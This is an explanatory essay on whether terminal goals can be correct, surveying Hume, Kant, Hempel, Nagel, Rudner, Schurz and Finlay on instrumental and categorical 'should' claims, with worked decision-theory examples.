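# Can a terminal goal be correct? "Should" claims, stated ends and arguments about values

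## What is a terminal goal, and what could it mean to call one correct?

A terminal goal, which philosophers also call a final end, is something a person wants for its own sake. Whether such a goal can be correct or incorrect is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what value claims mean and whether any of them are true. One view, defended both in academic philosophy and on internet forums, is that "you should do X" has testable content only once somebody names an end, because the claim is then about how well X serves that end. A terminal goal serves no further end, so on this view there is nothing to test it against, and it cannot be correct or incorrect. Much of the argument over this view depends on what "correct" means, and the word can mean at least four things.

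### Where the "why?" questions stop

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he exercises to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Hume thought the man could not answer if asked why he hates pain. The man might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but then he could not say why he wants pleasure. Hume thought every such chain must end in something desirable on its own account, because people cannot go on forever wanting each thing only for the sake of the next.

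Exercise, health, work and money are all means in this story, since each helps to bring about something else. Most of them are also ends, since something else serves them. An end here is any outcome or activity that an action may serve, even one that nobody wants, such as the extinction of the house sparrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), writers use "end" sometimes for an action, such as lighting a room, and sometimes for a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. Both uses fit the definition. A terminal goal is an end that somebody wants for its own sake. An instrumental claim is a claim that some action serves a stated end, or serves it better than the alternatives.

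### Where goals sit in a decision

English blurs the line between means and terminal goals, because "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the forum post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, tried to restore it with a decision procedure that has four parts:

- a list of possible outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies)
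- a list of possible actions (give her penicillin, don't)
- a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies)
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome for each action (she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't)

The procedure scores each action A by its expected utility, which is the utility of every outcome O multiplied by the probability of O given A, all added up:

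EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and doing without it scores 0.3. The procedure selects the option with the higher score, so the sister gets the injection.

Terminal goals are represented in the utility function, which assigns utilities to outcomes. Penicillin is not an outcome, so its expected utility depends entirely on how likely it makes each outcome. Suppose her brother comes to believe that penicillin would cut her chance of survival to 0.1. Its expected utility falls to 0.1 and he withholds it, though his terminal goal hasn't changed.

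If we keep the probabilities the same but swap the utilities, so that her death counts 1 and her survival 0, penicillin scores 0.1 and withholding it scores 0.7. Yudkowsky does not run this case, but his formula covers it. The procedure picks withholding, with no sign of error. Wrong beliefs can make it pick an action that works against the goal, but no step checks the goal itself. This roughly illustrates the view under examination. It isn't yet an argument for that view, because a procedure that takes utilities as inputs can't be expected to test them.

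A goal can be terminal and still be outweighed by others. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would let her die and grieve, but he would still have wanted her to live for her own sake. In the procedure, "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is just another outcome, with a very low utility.

A terminal goal also does not have to be a state of the agent's own mind, although both of Hume's chains end in pleasure or pain. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. Her goal is a future in which he is alive. This counts against the familiar claim that a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well, because this mother never gets that happiness.

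People can also be wrong about which terminal goals they have. Somebody who campaigns for a gun ban may think that less crime is her terminal goal, and then notice that she wants less crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. Yudkowsky thinks that we don't know our own values and can only try to discover them, making many errors along the way. These are errors about what a person wants, and they leave open whether wanting it could itself be an error.

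### Two kinds of "should"

Immanuel Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, sorted "ought" sentences by whether they depend on a purpose. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a necessary means to something else that an agent wills, or might will, so it applies only if the agent has that end. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself and is meant to apply whatever the agent wants.

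Kant illustrates hypothetical imperatives with two instructions, one for a physician who wants to cure a patient and one for a poisoner who wants to kill. As instructions they are of equal value, because each serves its purpose perfectly, regardless of whether that purpose is rational or good.

Kant also classed advice about happiness as hypothetical imperatives, even though he held that every human being wants happiness by natural necessity. So even a goal that everyone shares yields only hypothetical imperatives. Kant distinguished these from categorical imperatives on the grounds that they stop binding us if we give up the purpose. For example, someone who wants to bisect a line should draw two intersecting arcs from its ends, but this rule no longer applies if they stop caring about bisecting the line.

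Kant believed that there is exactly one categorical imperative, which is to act only on a principle that you could will to become a universal law. He conceded that no example could prove that such an imperative exists. "Do not make lying promises" looks categorical, but a person who obeys it may be moved by a fear of losing people's trust, perhaps without noticing. So he tried to establish that the imperative exists by an argument that doesn't depend on experience.

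Kant's formula is also difficult to use in defence of correct terminal goals because it concerns the principle behind an action rather than its intended result, so it does not name an outcome to pursue. A reader could accept the formula and still doubt that any terminal goal is correct. A categorical "should" claim can establish a correct terminal goal only if it includes the goal, as in "reduce suffering, whatever you happen to want".

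### Hume on preferences and on "ought"

The best-known argument that preferences lie beyond rational criticism predates Kant's book and comes from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume distinguished beliefs from passions, which for him include desires as well as emotions. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it is false if the world is otherwise. Hume held that a passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't misrepresent the world and can't be contrary to truth or reason.

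Hume allowed that we can loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a false belief, as when I long for a fruit that I wrongly take to be delicious, or it may lead me to choose means that won't achieve what I am after. In both cases the fault lies in the judgment, and the longing, or the wish to take those means, goes away once I see my mistake. Without such a mistake, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion. This is why Hume notoriously wrote that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. In the example that follows, which is often forgotten, a man chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. Hume did not think that reason condemned that choice either, so his argument does not favour selfishness.

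Part of Hume's argument looks weak. He says that being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does, but people are usually angry *at* someone, and a desire is always *for* something. His conclusion can survive this objection, because someone who wants rain isn't thereby asserting that it is raining, so a dry day doesn't show the desire to be false, even though the desire is about rain. This leaves open whether a desire could be mistaken in a different way from a belief.

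In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Adrian Piper gives cases of people whose ends strike many of us as irrational in some further sense, even though they need not have false beliefs or choose bad means. One is John Rawls's man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. Another is Howard Hughes in his last years, who, as Piper describes him, wanted to lie drugged in a dark, sealed room, away from all human contact, watching old movies. Piper admits that this further sense of irrationality is "unexplicated". Our reaction is some evidence that we hold terminal goals to a standard, but it is harder to say whether that standard is anything more than our own distaste.

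Later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume complained that writers on morality begin with ordinary statements about what is and is not the case, then, without warning, use "ought" in every sentence. He argued that because "ought" expresses a new relation, a writer should explain that relation and give a reason for thinking it follows from statements of such a different kind. Later philosophers turned this into "Hume's Law", the thesis that no "is" entails an "ought", though Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, warns that the interpretation of the passage is controversial.

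Hume gives little support to the view that value claims are empty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he denied that moral evaluation comes from reason *alone*, since it also needs feeling. Peter Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), insists that Hume was not a moral sceptic, and quotes his later remark that people who deny the reality of moral distinctions are "disingenuous disputants".

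Still, the view that ties "should" to ends can be read as one reply to Hume's demand for an explanation. On this reading, the new relation that "should" expresses is between an action and an end it serves. That is an ordinary relation, which we can investigate as we investigate whether penicillin cures pneumonia.

### Four things "correct" might mean

If the grass-counter asks whether his goal is correct, he might be asking whether it meets some chosen standard. The goal does very well by the standard of harming nobody, but badly by the standard of developing one's talents. Anyone can check such a claim, but someone who doesn't care about the standard can dismiss the claim.

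He might be asking whether he would keep the goal after learning the relevant facts and thinking it through. The answer is a fact about him, though possibly one he would find hard to discover. His neighbour could reflect just as carefully and settle on a different goal, and then both goals would be correct in this sense.

Or he might want to know whether it is true, without reference to any end, that he should pursue the goal, which is a much bigger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two families of theory that disagree about such claims, using the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. On a desire-based theory, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires for things in themselves, so the madman ought to press the button. On a value-based theory, the ends people ought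 to achieve depend on what is valuable independently of their desires, so presumably he ought not to. Both sides can agree that pressing it would fit his other attitudes. A value-based theorist thinks some terminal goals are correct without reference to an end, and that the madman's isn't one of them.

Finally, a goal might be uniquely correct, meaning that it is the *only* goal for which "this should be pursued" is true without reference to any end. Someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship are both worth pursuing, whatever anybody wants, believes in correct terminal goals but not in a uniquely correct one. An argument against uniqueness may therefore not affect her view, but an argument that no goal is correct without reference to an end would refute both her view and the view that there is a single supreme goal.

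### The position in three steps

The view under examination is about correctness without reference to an end, and therefore about unique correctness too. Its defenders can happily grant that goals meet chosen standards or survive reflection. It goes like this:

1. Relative to an end, "you should do X" is testable, because it says how well X serves that end.
2. "Should" claims have no other content.
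3. So no terminal goal is correct.

To get from the first two steps to the third, read "this goal is correct" as "you should pursue this goal". By step 2, that sentence must mean that pursuing the goal serves some end. If the end is a different one, we are assessing the goal as a means. If it is the goal itself, we learn only that pursuing the goal serves the goal, which is just as true of the poisoner's goal as of the physician's. (Some defenders add a regress argument, on which every standard for testing goals would need a further standard behind it.)

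Someone could reject any one of the steps without rejecting the others. Noncognitivists, who think that value judgments express attitudes or prescriptions and are neither true nor false, could reject the first, though it can look like common ground and the philosopher of science Carl Hempel drew a line between two kinds of value judgment at about the same point. They could say that "you should press the button" still recommends pressing it after the speaker has named the end, and that testing the button can't settle whether to recommend pressing it. They would accept the conclusion, but for different reasons. Kant accepted the first step and rejected the second, because he thought that some "should" claims hold whatever our purposes are. A more pessimistic philosopher could agree with Kant about what people mean by such claims but think that all of them are false, and so reach the third step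 without the second.

A reader could also accept the first two steps and reject the third. The argument depends on reading "this goal is correct" as a "should" claim, but it might instead mean that the goal is good, or worth wanting. A defender of the position would then have to show that "good" and "worth wanting" also have no content until somebody names an end.

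## What can be tested in a "should" claim once its end is named?

Carl Hempel reached the first step of this position in *Science and Human Values* (1960), where he asked whether the methods of science could establish moral norms. His example was the claim that it is better to bring children up permissively than strictly. Research might confirm that a strict upbringing breeds resentment and guilt and stunts a child's initiative, while a permissive one makes for happier and more resourceful children. Hempel thought such findings would show only that a permissive upbringing is better *if* we want our children to grow up happy, secure and creative.

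Hempel called a "should" claim with a named end a relative, or instrumental, judgment of value. On his account, "action M is good for attaining goal G" means either that M will definitely or probably lead to G, or that G will definitely or probably not come about without M. Neither version contains "good", "better" or "ought", and researchers can test both as they test other claims about what leads to what.

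A "should" claim requires more than that the means would achieve the end. Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements* (2024), points out that breaking through a wall is one way to let fresh air into a room, but someone who wants fresh air still shouldn't do it, because she could open a window. He therefore allows "should" to pass from an end to a means only when the means is necessary or is the best one available. He writes the first case as □(A → B), therefore OA → OB, which means that if A can't happen without B, then if A is obligatory, so is B. In the second case, calling a means the best requires comparing its advantages and disadvantages, which Schurz concedes is strictly speaking an evaluation. He therefore moves that evaluation into the "if" clause, so the claim becomes that you should open the window if you want fresh air *and* would rather not damage the wall.

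### Judgments with no "if"

An instrumental claim doesn't determine which goal we should pursue. Hempel's example is a patient who is incurably ill and suffering intolerably. A doctor may know that a large dose of morphine would end the suffering, and she may also know how to prolong both the patient's life and the suffering. To choose, she needs what Hempel called a categorical judgment of value, an unconditional judgment that one of these outcomes is better than the other.

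Hempel argued that we can't test a categorical judgment such as "killing is evil", because it neither describes anything we could observe directly nor implies that we would observe one thing rather than another under given conditions. He contrasted it with the claim that many religions condemn killing as evil, which we can check. He concluded that "killing is evil" is neither true nor false, and that people use it to express a standard of conduct and perhaps their own approval or commitment.

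Hempel didn't think a study of human needs could fill the gap. Anyone who argues from needs to a moral conclusion has to assume that it is right to meet people's needs. Because needs conflict, they also have to assume an order of priority. He also denied that his argument makes all systems of values equally good, since that claim is itself a categorical judgment.

Hempel imagined consulting Laplace's demon, a being that knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, to show how much would remain undecided. The demon could describe every consequence of each option, but we would still have to decide which set of consequences was best. The example assumes part of what Hempel wanted to establish, because the demon's knowledge is limited to physical states and laws of nature. Someone who believes that certain goals are worth pursuing, whatever anybody wants, will say that the demon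 doesn't know which goals those are.

Herbert Feigl, another philosopher of science, had drawn much the same line ten years earlier. According to Franco's *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, Feigl thought researchers can settle questions about means by observation and experiment, as long as everyone shares the end. But a person can accept that a policy would achieve its end and still reject the policy because she rejects the end. Feigl thought people might go on disagreeing about ends however much they knew. He also held that a scientific statement can't contain words like "should" or "ought".

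### Two drugs and a threshold

Suppose Mira expects a migraine tomorrow and can take one of two drugs. Drug A prevents the migraine with probability 0.70 and drug B with probability 0.55. "A is better than B for preventing tomorrow's migraine" is an instrumental claim with a named end, so doctors can test it in a trial, and in this example it is true.

Mira also has an exam tomorrow and wants to be alert. Her probability of being alert is 0.40 with A and 0.90 with B, so B is better for that end. Both instrumental claims are true, but they support different drugs.

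One way to combine the two ends is to give freedom from migraine a weight w, between 0 and 1, give alertness the remaining weight 1 − w, and add up:

Score of A = 0.70w + 0.40(1 − w)

Score of B = 0.55w + 0.90(1 − w)

A scores higher than B when 0.15w is greater than 0.50(1 − w), where w is the weight Mira gives to avoiding the migraine. This happens when w is above 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77, so A is the better choice only if avoiding the migraine matters to her more than about 3.3 times as much as being alert. If she cares equally about the two ends, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.725, so she should take B. At a weight of 0.80, A scores slightly higher, 0.64 to 0.62.

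The threshold depends only on the four probabilities, so doctors could correct it with a better trial. If A turned out to leave people alert with probability 0.60, the threshold would fall to about 0.67. But no trial of these drugs could determine what w ought to be. A psychologist might learn from Mira's choices what weight she actually gives each end, but she could still wonder whether to care less about the exam.

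We can test w if both of Mira's ends serve a further end. Suppose she wants to avoid the migraine and stay alert only because she wants a high mark. Then we can measure how much each problem would lower her mark. If she would lose 20 marks to a migraine and 10 to drowsiness, she should expect to lose 12 with A and 10 with B, so B is better. This fixes w at two thirds. But it works only if the mark is all she cares about. If she also wants to avoid pain for its own sake, she has to weigh pain against marks, and that weight is untested. We can keep replacing weights with measurements as long as the ends are means to something else, but not once we reach two terminal goals.

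Even adding the scores is a choice, because alertness may be worth little to Mira if she spends the day with a migraine. If she only cares about being both alert and free of migraine, and the two outcomes are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.28 with A and 0.495 with B. B is then the better option, whatever the value of w.

### Side effects, risk and wording

If someone's only stated end is to prevent a migraine, drowsiness is a side effect. Schurz wants experts to list side effects whenever they recommend a means, because people who hear only "if you want to prevent a migraine, take A" may agree to something they would otherwise refuse. He criticises the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, for declaring in December 2020 that a hard lockdown was "absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view". In that statement, the academy did not weigh the costs of a lockdown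 against its expected benefits, and Schurz argues that facts about a virus can't settle how people should weigh health against freedom. A year later the academy set out two options, a lockdown for everyone or contact restrictions for the unvaccinated only, so people could reject the one it preferred without denying any of the science.

Some critics of value-free social science argue that a statement about means and ends involves a value judgment, because people value means as well as ends. Ernest Nagel, in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), replied with the case of a man who urgently needs a car. He can borrow the money from a bank, or without interest from friends, but he hates being indebted to friends. His dislike affects which loan he chooses, but not whether each loan would get him the car. Nagel's reply is right about "this loan would get him the car", but it doesn't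 cover "he should borrow from his friends", which could be false even though the loan would work. To assess that claim, we have to count his wish not to be indebted to them as another end.

Attitude to risk can matter even when there is only one end. Suppose Mira has no exam and wants only to spend as few hours as possible in pain. With A, she has a 0.70 chance of no migraine and a 0.30 chance of one that lasts ten hours, for an average of three hours. A third drug, C, would give her a migraine of exactly three hours. If she goes by the average, A and C are equally good. She will take C if she follows the maximin rule and chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, and A if she follows the maximax rule and chooses the option with the best possible outcome. Hempel concluded from conflicts like this that a decision needs a categorical judgment at two points, when we assign utilities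 to outcomes and when we choose a decision rule.

We could avoid this conclusion by saying that Mira hasn't fully stated her end. "Keep the worst case as short as possible" and "keep the average as short as possible" are different ends, and we can test the "should" claim relative to either. That seems fair, but to name her end fully, Mira would have to say everything that matters to her, how much each thing matters and which risks she is willing to run. People who say "you should take A" have rarely done this, so the claim we can test is usually more precise than the one they made.

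The end also needs a clear enough definition. Nagel's example is anemia. An anemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, but the normal number varies with factors such as age and altitude, so an investigator has to judge whether a given animal falls short of it. Nagel called this a *characterizing* value judgment, because it estimates how far something meets a standard. If the investigator also says that anemia is undesirable, she makes an *appraising* value judgment. Deploring the animal's anemia presupposes judging it anemic, but she can consistently call it anemic without deploring its condition.

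We need Nagel's characterizing judgments to test instrumental claims, though they aren't instrumental claims, since "this animal is anemic" doesn't describe what the animal's condition leads to. Suppose that of every 100 people who take A, 70 avoid a migraine, but 20 of those 70 have a dull headache all day. Of every 100 who take B, 55 avoid a migraine, and 2 of those 55 have the dull headache. If the end is to prevent a migraine, A is better, by 70 to 55. If it is to prevent any headache, B is better, by 53 to 50. Someone who tells Mira that A is better "for your head" hasn't specified which end they mean.

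Nagel admitted that people often use the same word to characterize something and to appraise it. A sociologist who calls an act cruel is normally also expressing disapproval, and so is a physicist who calls a pump inefficient. Nagel thought we could always separate the two judgments in principle, even where doing so is awkward in practice.

### How sure is sure enough?

Someone has to decide whether the evidence for Mira's probabilities is good enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision involves a value judgment. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's role, and evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be. We want much more evidence before we accept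 that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than before we accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

Suppose the figures for A and B come from a trial with 100 people on each drug, in which 70 avoided a migraine on A and 55 on B. If the drugs were equally effective, a gap at least this large would still occur about 3 times in 100. A researcher who tolerates a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists will accept that the drugs differ, but one who tolerates only 1 per cent won't. Both levels are common, and there is nothing sacred about them, according to a statistics textbook Rudner quotes.

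Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses and can instead assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95.

*A Historical Perspective on Value Judgments, Value-Neutrality, and Values in Science* (Franco, 2024) describes a different reply from Isaac Levi, who distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it for some practical purpose. A researcher could believe that A works better without having a view on whether to sell it. Levi thought the canons of inference, rather than anyone's interests, determine how probable a hypothesis must be before we accept it. James Leach objected that beliefs dispose people to act, so the consequences of acting on a false belief bear on whether it is reasonable to hold it.

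Levi seems right that people can believe things they have no plans to act on, but we can still ask why inference should follow his canons rather than others. Hempel answered that rules for accepting hypotheses are justified only relative to a goal. For pure science, that goal is roughly a reliable, extensive and systematic body of information. If we wanted an emotionally reassuring picture of the world instead, it would be unreasonable to insist on close agreement with the evidence. So on Hempel's account, even the rules of scientific testing are hypothetical imperatives.

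Schurz defends reporting probabilities and adds advice that depends on how bad each outcome would be for the person deciding. Suppose seismologists put the probability of a major earthquake in the next few days at p. Residents who stay at home will lose a large amount, Ch, if it comes, and nothing if it doesn't. Residents who leave will lose a smaller amount, Cl, either way. The expected loss from staying is p × Ch, so it is better to stay only if Cl/Ch is greater than p. If p is 5 per cent, the seismologists can advise residents to leave if being caught in the earthquake would be more than 20 times as bad for them as leaving. A mother with young children and a farmer with livestock can both use this advice and reach different decisions.

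Schurz also denies that Rudner's answer to Jeffrey leads to an endless regress. Suppose the seismologists are unsure about p, but are 95 per cent confident that it lies between 4 and 6 per cent. They can average over the range and go back to using 5 per cent. Most residents should make the same choice whichever figure in the range is right. Someone with a cost ratio of 1 to 10 should stay, and someone with a ratio of 1 to 100 should leave. But a resident with a ratio of 0.045 should leave if she uses the average and stay if she uses the bottom of the range. Schurz accepts that using the range can produce stalemates. Attitude to risk therefore still matters for a few people, though much less than Rudner's argument suggests.

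None of these arguments makes an instrumental claim true for one person and false for another. Whether A prevents more migraines than B is the same fact for a cautious researcher and a bold one. Rudner showed at most that they need some further end to decide when to stop investigating. He wanted a "science of ethics" to determine which value decisions scientists ought to make. If the position in three steps is right, that science could only establish which decisions serve which ends.

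### From "untestable" to "without content"

Hempel, Feigl and Nagel give good support to the first step of the position, provided that we state the end fully. The second step, that "should" claims have no other content, doesn't follow from the first. Someone might bridge the gap with verificationism, the principle that a sentence has content only if some possible observation would count for or against it. (Verificationists usually make an exception for logic, mathematics and definitions.)

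Hempel's conclusion about value judgments was more modest. He thought "killing is evil" expresses a standard, which we can understand without being able to test it, just as we understand "shut the door". So he could agree that no terminal goal is correct, but he would reject the second step, since on his account categorical judgments express standards and instrumental claims don't.

Even Hempel's conclusion that such judgments are neither true nor false needs more argument than he gave. In *Confirmability and Confirmation* (reprinted 1981), Feigl offered a general reason to distrust untestable claims. He complained that people who speculate about the ether or group minds tend to protect their claims from every possible test, until the claims lose whatever meaning they had. This is convincing when a claim is supposed to explain events. If I say that a group mind caused a riot, but admit that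 everything would have looked the same without it, I have stopped explaining the riot. But someone who says that cruelty is wrong typically isn't trying to predict or explain anything, so she hasn't given up an explanation if her claim can't be tested.

Hempel's test also has a technical problem. He asked whether we can infer observable consequences from "killing is evil", but we can rarely infer them from a scientific hypothesis alone. To get from "the earth is a sphere" to "ships sink below the horizon", we also need to assume that light travels in roughly straight lines. Rudner quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that experience confirms science as a whole, not statement by statement. If we allow extra assumptions, we can infer observations from "killing is evil" too. Combined with "most people come to condemn what is evil", it implies that most people will come to condemn killing.

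We could make almost any sentence testable by adding an assumption like this, so a verificationist can reasonably insist that we be able to check the assumption separately. We can check how light travels without knowing the shape of the earth, but we can't check whether people condemn what is evil without already knowing what is evil. Moral claims therefore do differ from ordinary hypotheses in what independent evidence we have, but it isn't obvious why that should decide whether a sentence has content.

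Some philosophers think we do have such evidence. Franco reports that Elizabeth Anderson treats emotional experience as evidence for and against value judgments. For example, someone who wins the status she always wanted and finds it hollow might conclude that status wasn't worth pursuing. Hempel could reply that she has only discovered that status doesn't satisfy her, and that she needs a further value judgment to conclude that it wasn't worth pursuing. Audrey Yap worries instead that people could use an empirical account of value judgments to call their prejudices objectively true.

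Verificationism also has trouble with its own test, since no observation seems to count for or against the claim that "a sentence has content only if some possible observation would count for or against it". If the claim is a report of how people use the word "content", we can test it, but it looks false, since most people think they understand "killing is evil" and can disagree about it. If it is a definition, anyone who uses the word differently can ignore it.

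A verificationist could say instead that the principle is a rule we should adopt because it serves a purpose, such as keeping our discussions to questions that evidence can settle. Feigl, in *On the Vindication of Induction*, called this kind of practical justification "vindication" and applied it to rules for making predictions. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, similarly treated the choice of a language for science as a practical question with no true or false answer. This reply is consistent and fits the position rather well, because "adopt this rule if you want disputes that evidence can settle" is an instrumental claim.

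But the reply makes the rule much weaker. Someone who wants to know whether any goal is worth pursuing for its own sake has a different purpose from the rule's supporters, and the rule gives her no reason to think her question is empty. It only excludes her question from the kind they want to discuss. To establish the second step, they need an argument about what people mean by "should", including when people make moral claims and don't seem to have any end in mind.

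## Do moral "should" claims also refer to an end?

The philosopher Stephen Finlay thinks moral claims such as "you shouldn't torture anyone" refer to an end, even though the people who make them rarely state it. He set out this end-relational theory in *Oughts and Ends* (2009, reprinted 2021) and developed it in a book, *Confusion of Tongues* (2014). He writes about "ought", but the difference between "ought" and "should" doesn't matter here.

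Finlay argues that a single definition of "ought" covers what we say about the weather, means to ends and morality, so we don't need a special moral "ought". His argument doesn't rely on the idea that untestable sentences lack content. If he is right about what people mean, he has established the position's second step, that "should" claims have no content beyond how well something serves an end.

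### From rain to advice

People can use "ought" without giving advice. On Finlay's account, "it ought to rain tomorrow" means that rain is more likely, in the given circumstances, than any relevant alternative, which here is probably a dry day. Such a claim needn't be a prediction, because people can also say "it ought to have rained today, but it didn't".

Finlay also considers "in order to earn money, you must have a job". "Must" ordinarily means that something is true in every possibility that fits the circumstances. He thinks it means the same here, and that "in order to earn money" adds your earning money to the circumstances. So, on his account, the sentence means that you have a job in every possibility where the circumstances hold and you earn money. The sentence is useful advice for anyone who wants money, but this definition of "must" contains no word like "good" or "duty".

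He treats "ought" in the same way. "To evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" means that, given the circumstances and given that Max evades arrest, he is more likely to mingle with the crowd than to do any of the relevant alternatives. With e for the end, C for the circumstances and p for the action, "in order that e, it ought to be that p" means:

P(p | C, e) > P(q | C, e) for every relevant alternative q

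Suppose Max mingles in 45 per cent of the possibilities in which he gets away, slips out of the back door in 35 per cent and hides in the cellar in 20 per cent. Then he ought to mingle, even though he does so in fewer than half of them. "He must mingle" would be true only if he mingled in all of them, while "he may mingle" is true if he mingles in any. This explains why "must" implies "ought" and "ought" implies "may", but not the reverse.

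### The better method that few people use

Finlay's formula looks backwards. To find the best means, we normally ask how likely the end is given the means, but Finlay asks how likely the means is given the end. These two probabilities can favour different means. Suppose 10,000 people try to give up smoking. One in 100 uses method M, which works 90 per cent of the time, and the rest use method N, which works 20 per cent of the time. M produces 90 successes and N produces 1,980. Someone who gives up smoking is therefore far more likely to have used N, so the formula seems to imply that smokers ought to use N, even though M is obviously the better means.

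Finlay saw this problem and answers that C leaves out how likely people are to choose each means. Someone who gives advice treats the other person's decision as open, so it doesn't matter what people tend to choose. We should therefore start from circumstances in which each option is equally likely. If 5,000 people use each method, M produces 4,500 successes and N produces 1,000, so M's share of the successes rises to about 82 per cent.

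Bayes' theorem shows why this works in general:

P(M | e) / P(N | e) = [P(e | M) / P(e | N)] × [P(M) / P(N)]

In the original case, the right-hand side is 4.5 × 1/99, or about 0.045. If M and N are equally likely, the last fraction is 1, so a successful person is always more likely to have used the method that works better.

Daan Evers (2010), in *The End-Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Weight of Reasons*, noticed that the result can be distorted not only by people's choices but also by one method being harder to carry out. Suppose 5,000 smokers attempt each method, but only one in ten manages to carry out M, and the others go on smoking. M then produces 450 successes to N's 1,000, so N comes out ahead, although M works far better for anyone who manages it. Finlay suggested to Evers that people must be equally likely to *perform* each means, not just to attempt it. With that change,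 M comes out ahead again.

Evers worried that this might build in a false assumption. Winning the lottery is one way to get rich, but to make "you ought to win the lottery" true, we would have to pretend that winning is much more likely than it is. He concluded that we can refuse to pretend this, and then the sentence is false. That seems right, since at most you ought to *try* to win. The distinction between trying to do something and doing it also helps with the smokers. Anyone deciding what to attempt should attempt N, which has a 20 per cent chance of success, rather than M, which has a 9 per cent chance. So the formula gives sensible answers, provided we are clear about whether we are comparing attempts or performances.

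Evers still finds it counterintuitive that advice is about which means a successful person probably used. Even if the best means is always the most likely one, calling a means the best and calling it the most likely could be different claims that are true in the same cases. He doesn't think this objection is decisive, because Finlay's account lets "ought" work like "must" and like the "ought" in "it ought to rain".

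### Ends the agent doesn't have

In the formula, an end is just a possible outcome, whether or not Max wants it. "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" can be true even if he would rather hand himself in. So Finlay isn't claiming that every "ought" is a hypothetical imperative in Kant's sense, which applies only to people who have the end.

This helps him with a familiar problem. From "if Max wants to evade arrest, he ought to mingle with the crowd" and "Max wants to evade arrest", it seems to follow that he ought to mingle. But perhaps he ought to surrender, and by the same reasoning a poisoner ought to use the most reliable poison. On Finlay's reading, the condition is that Max *does* evade arrest, and his wanting to doesn't satisfy it, so the conclusion doesn't follow. He applied this treatment to other principles of the same kind in *What ought probably means,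 and why you can't detach it* (2009). (He also denies that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, which is a separate question.)

Someone could object that "in order to evade arrest" only explains why Max ought to mingle, so the claim is false if he ought to surrender. Finlay accepts that we sometimes use the phrase this way. But even if Finlay's friend Clifford convinces him that Max ought to surrender, Finlay can still ask whether, in order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd, and Clifford can say yes without contradicting himself.

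A more awkward case arises if the surest way for Max to evade arrest is to shoot himself. Finlay replies that the speaker presumably means "evade arrest unharmed", or isn't counting suicide as a relevant alternative. As with Mira's migraine, the remedy is to state the end more fully.

### What a speaker does by leaving the end out

A speaker can use a sentence to recommend something even if the recommendation isn't part of the sentence's meaning. Alex Gregory (2015), in his review of Finlay's *Confusion of Tongues*, imagines telling someone who is kicking a photocopier, "To make it scan, you have to log in first". The sentence states only a fact about the photocopier, but the speaker uses it to recommend logging in. Finlay thinks moral claims work in a similar way.

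The difficulty is that people keep making moral claims to hearers who don't share the end. Finlay would stop telling Max that he ought to mingle with the crowd if he learned that Max had no wish to get away. But he would still say that Grover ought to brush his teeth more often, even if Grover didn't care about his health. This persistence makes an "ought" look categorical.

Finlay can supply ends for such claims. He can say that Grover ought to brush his teeth in order to preserve his health, and that citizens ought not to condone torture by their government, so that innocent people do not suffer. The variety of ends also explains why what we morally ought to do can differ from what we legally or prudentially ought to do. But he still has to explain how a hearer knows which end the speaker means, and why anyone would tell Grover what serves an end he doesn't care about.

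Finlay's explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. People normally leave an end unstated when everyone present knows what it is and cares about it. A speaker who leaves it unstated when Grover plainly doesn't care is talking as if he did. Finlay compares this to announcing, "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!", when somebody evidently does. Speakers can demand that people make something true by talking as if it already were. So the speaker is demanding that Grover care about his health and act accordingly, though "ought" itself still only relates brushing to health.

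Hearers can often work out the end from what they know about the speaker, or from their society's morality, which Finlay regards as an institution based on expecting people to have certain ends. When they can't, he suggests, the speaker might mean only that *some* important end requires the action, as a parent might when saying "You ought to eat your veggies!", and might be wrong about that. He also suggests that the speaker might be pretending there is such an end, or using "ought" purely to make a demand, without thinking about its meaning, as an atheist might say "Thank God for that!"

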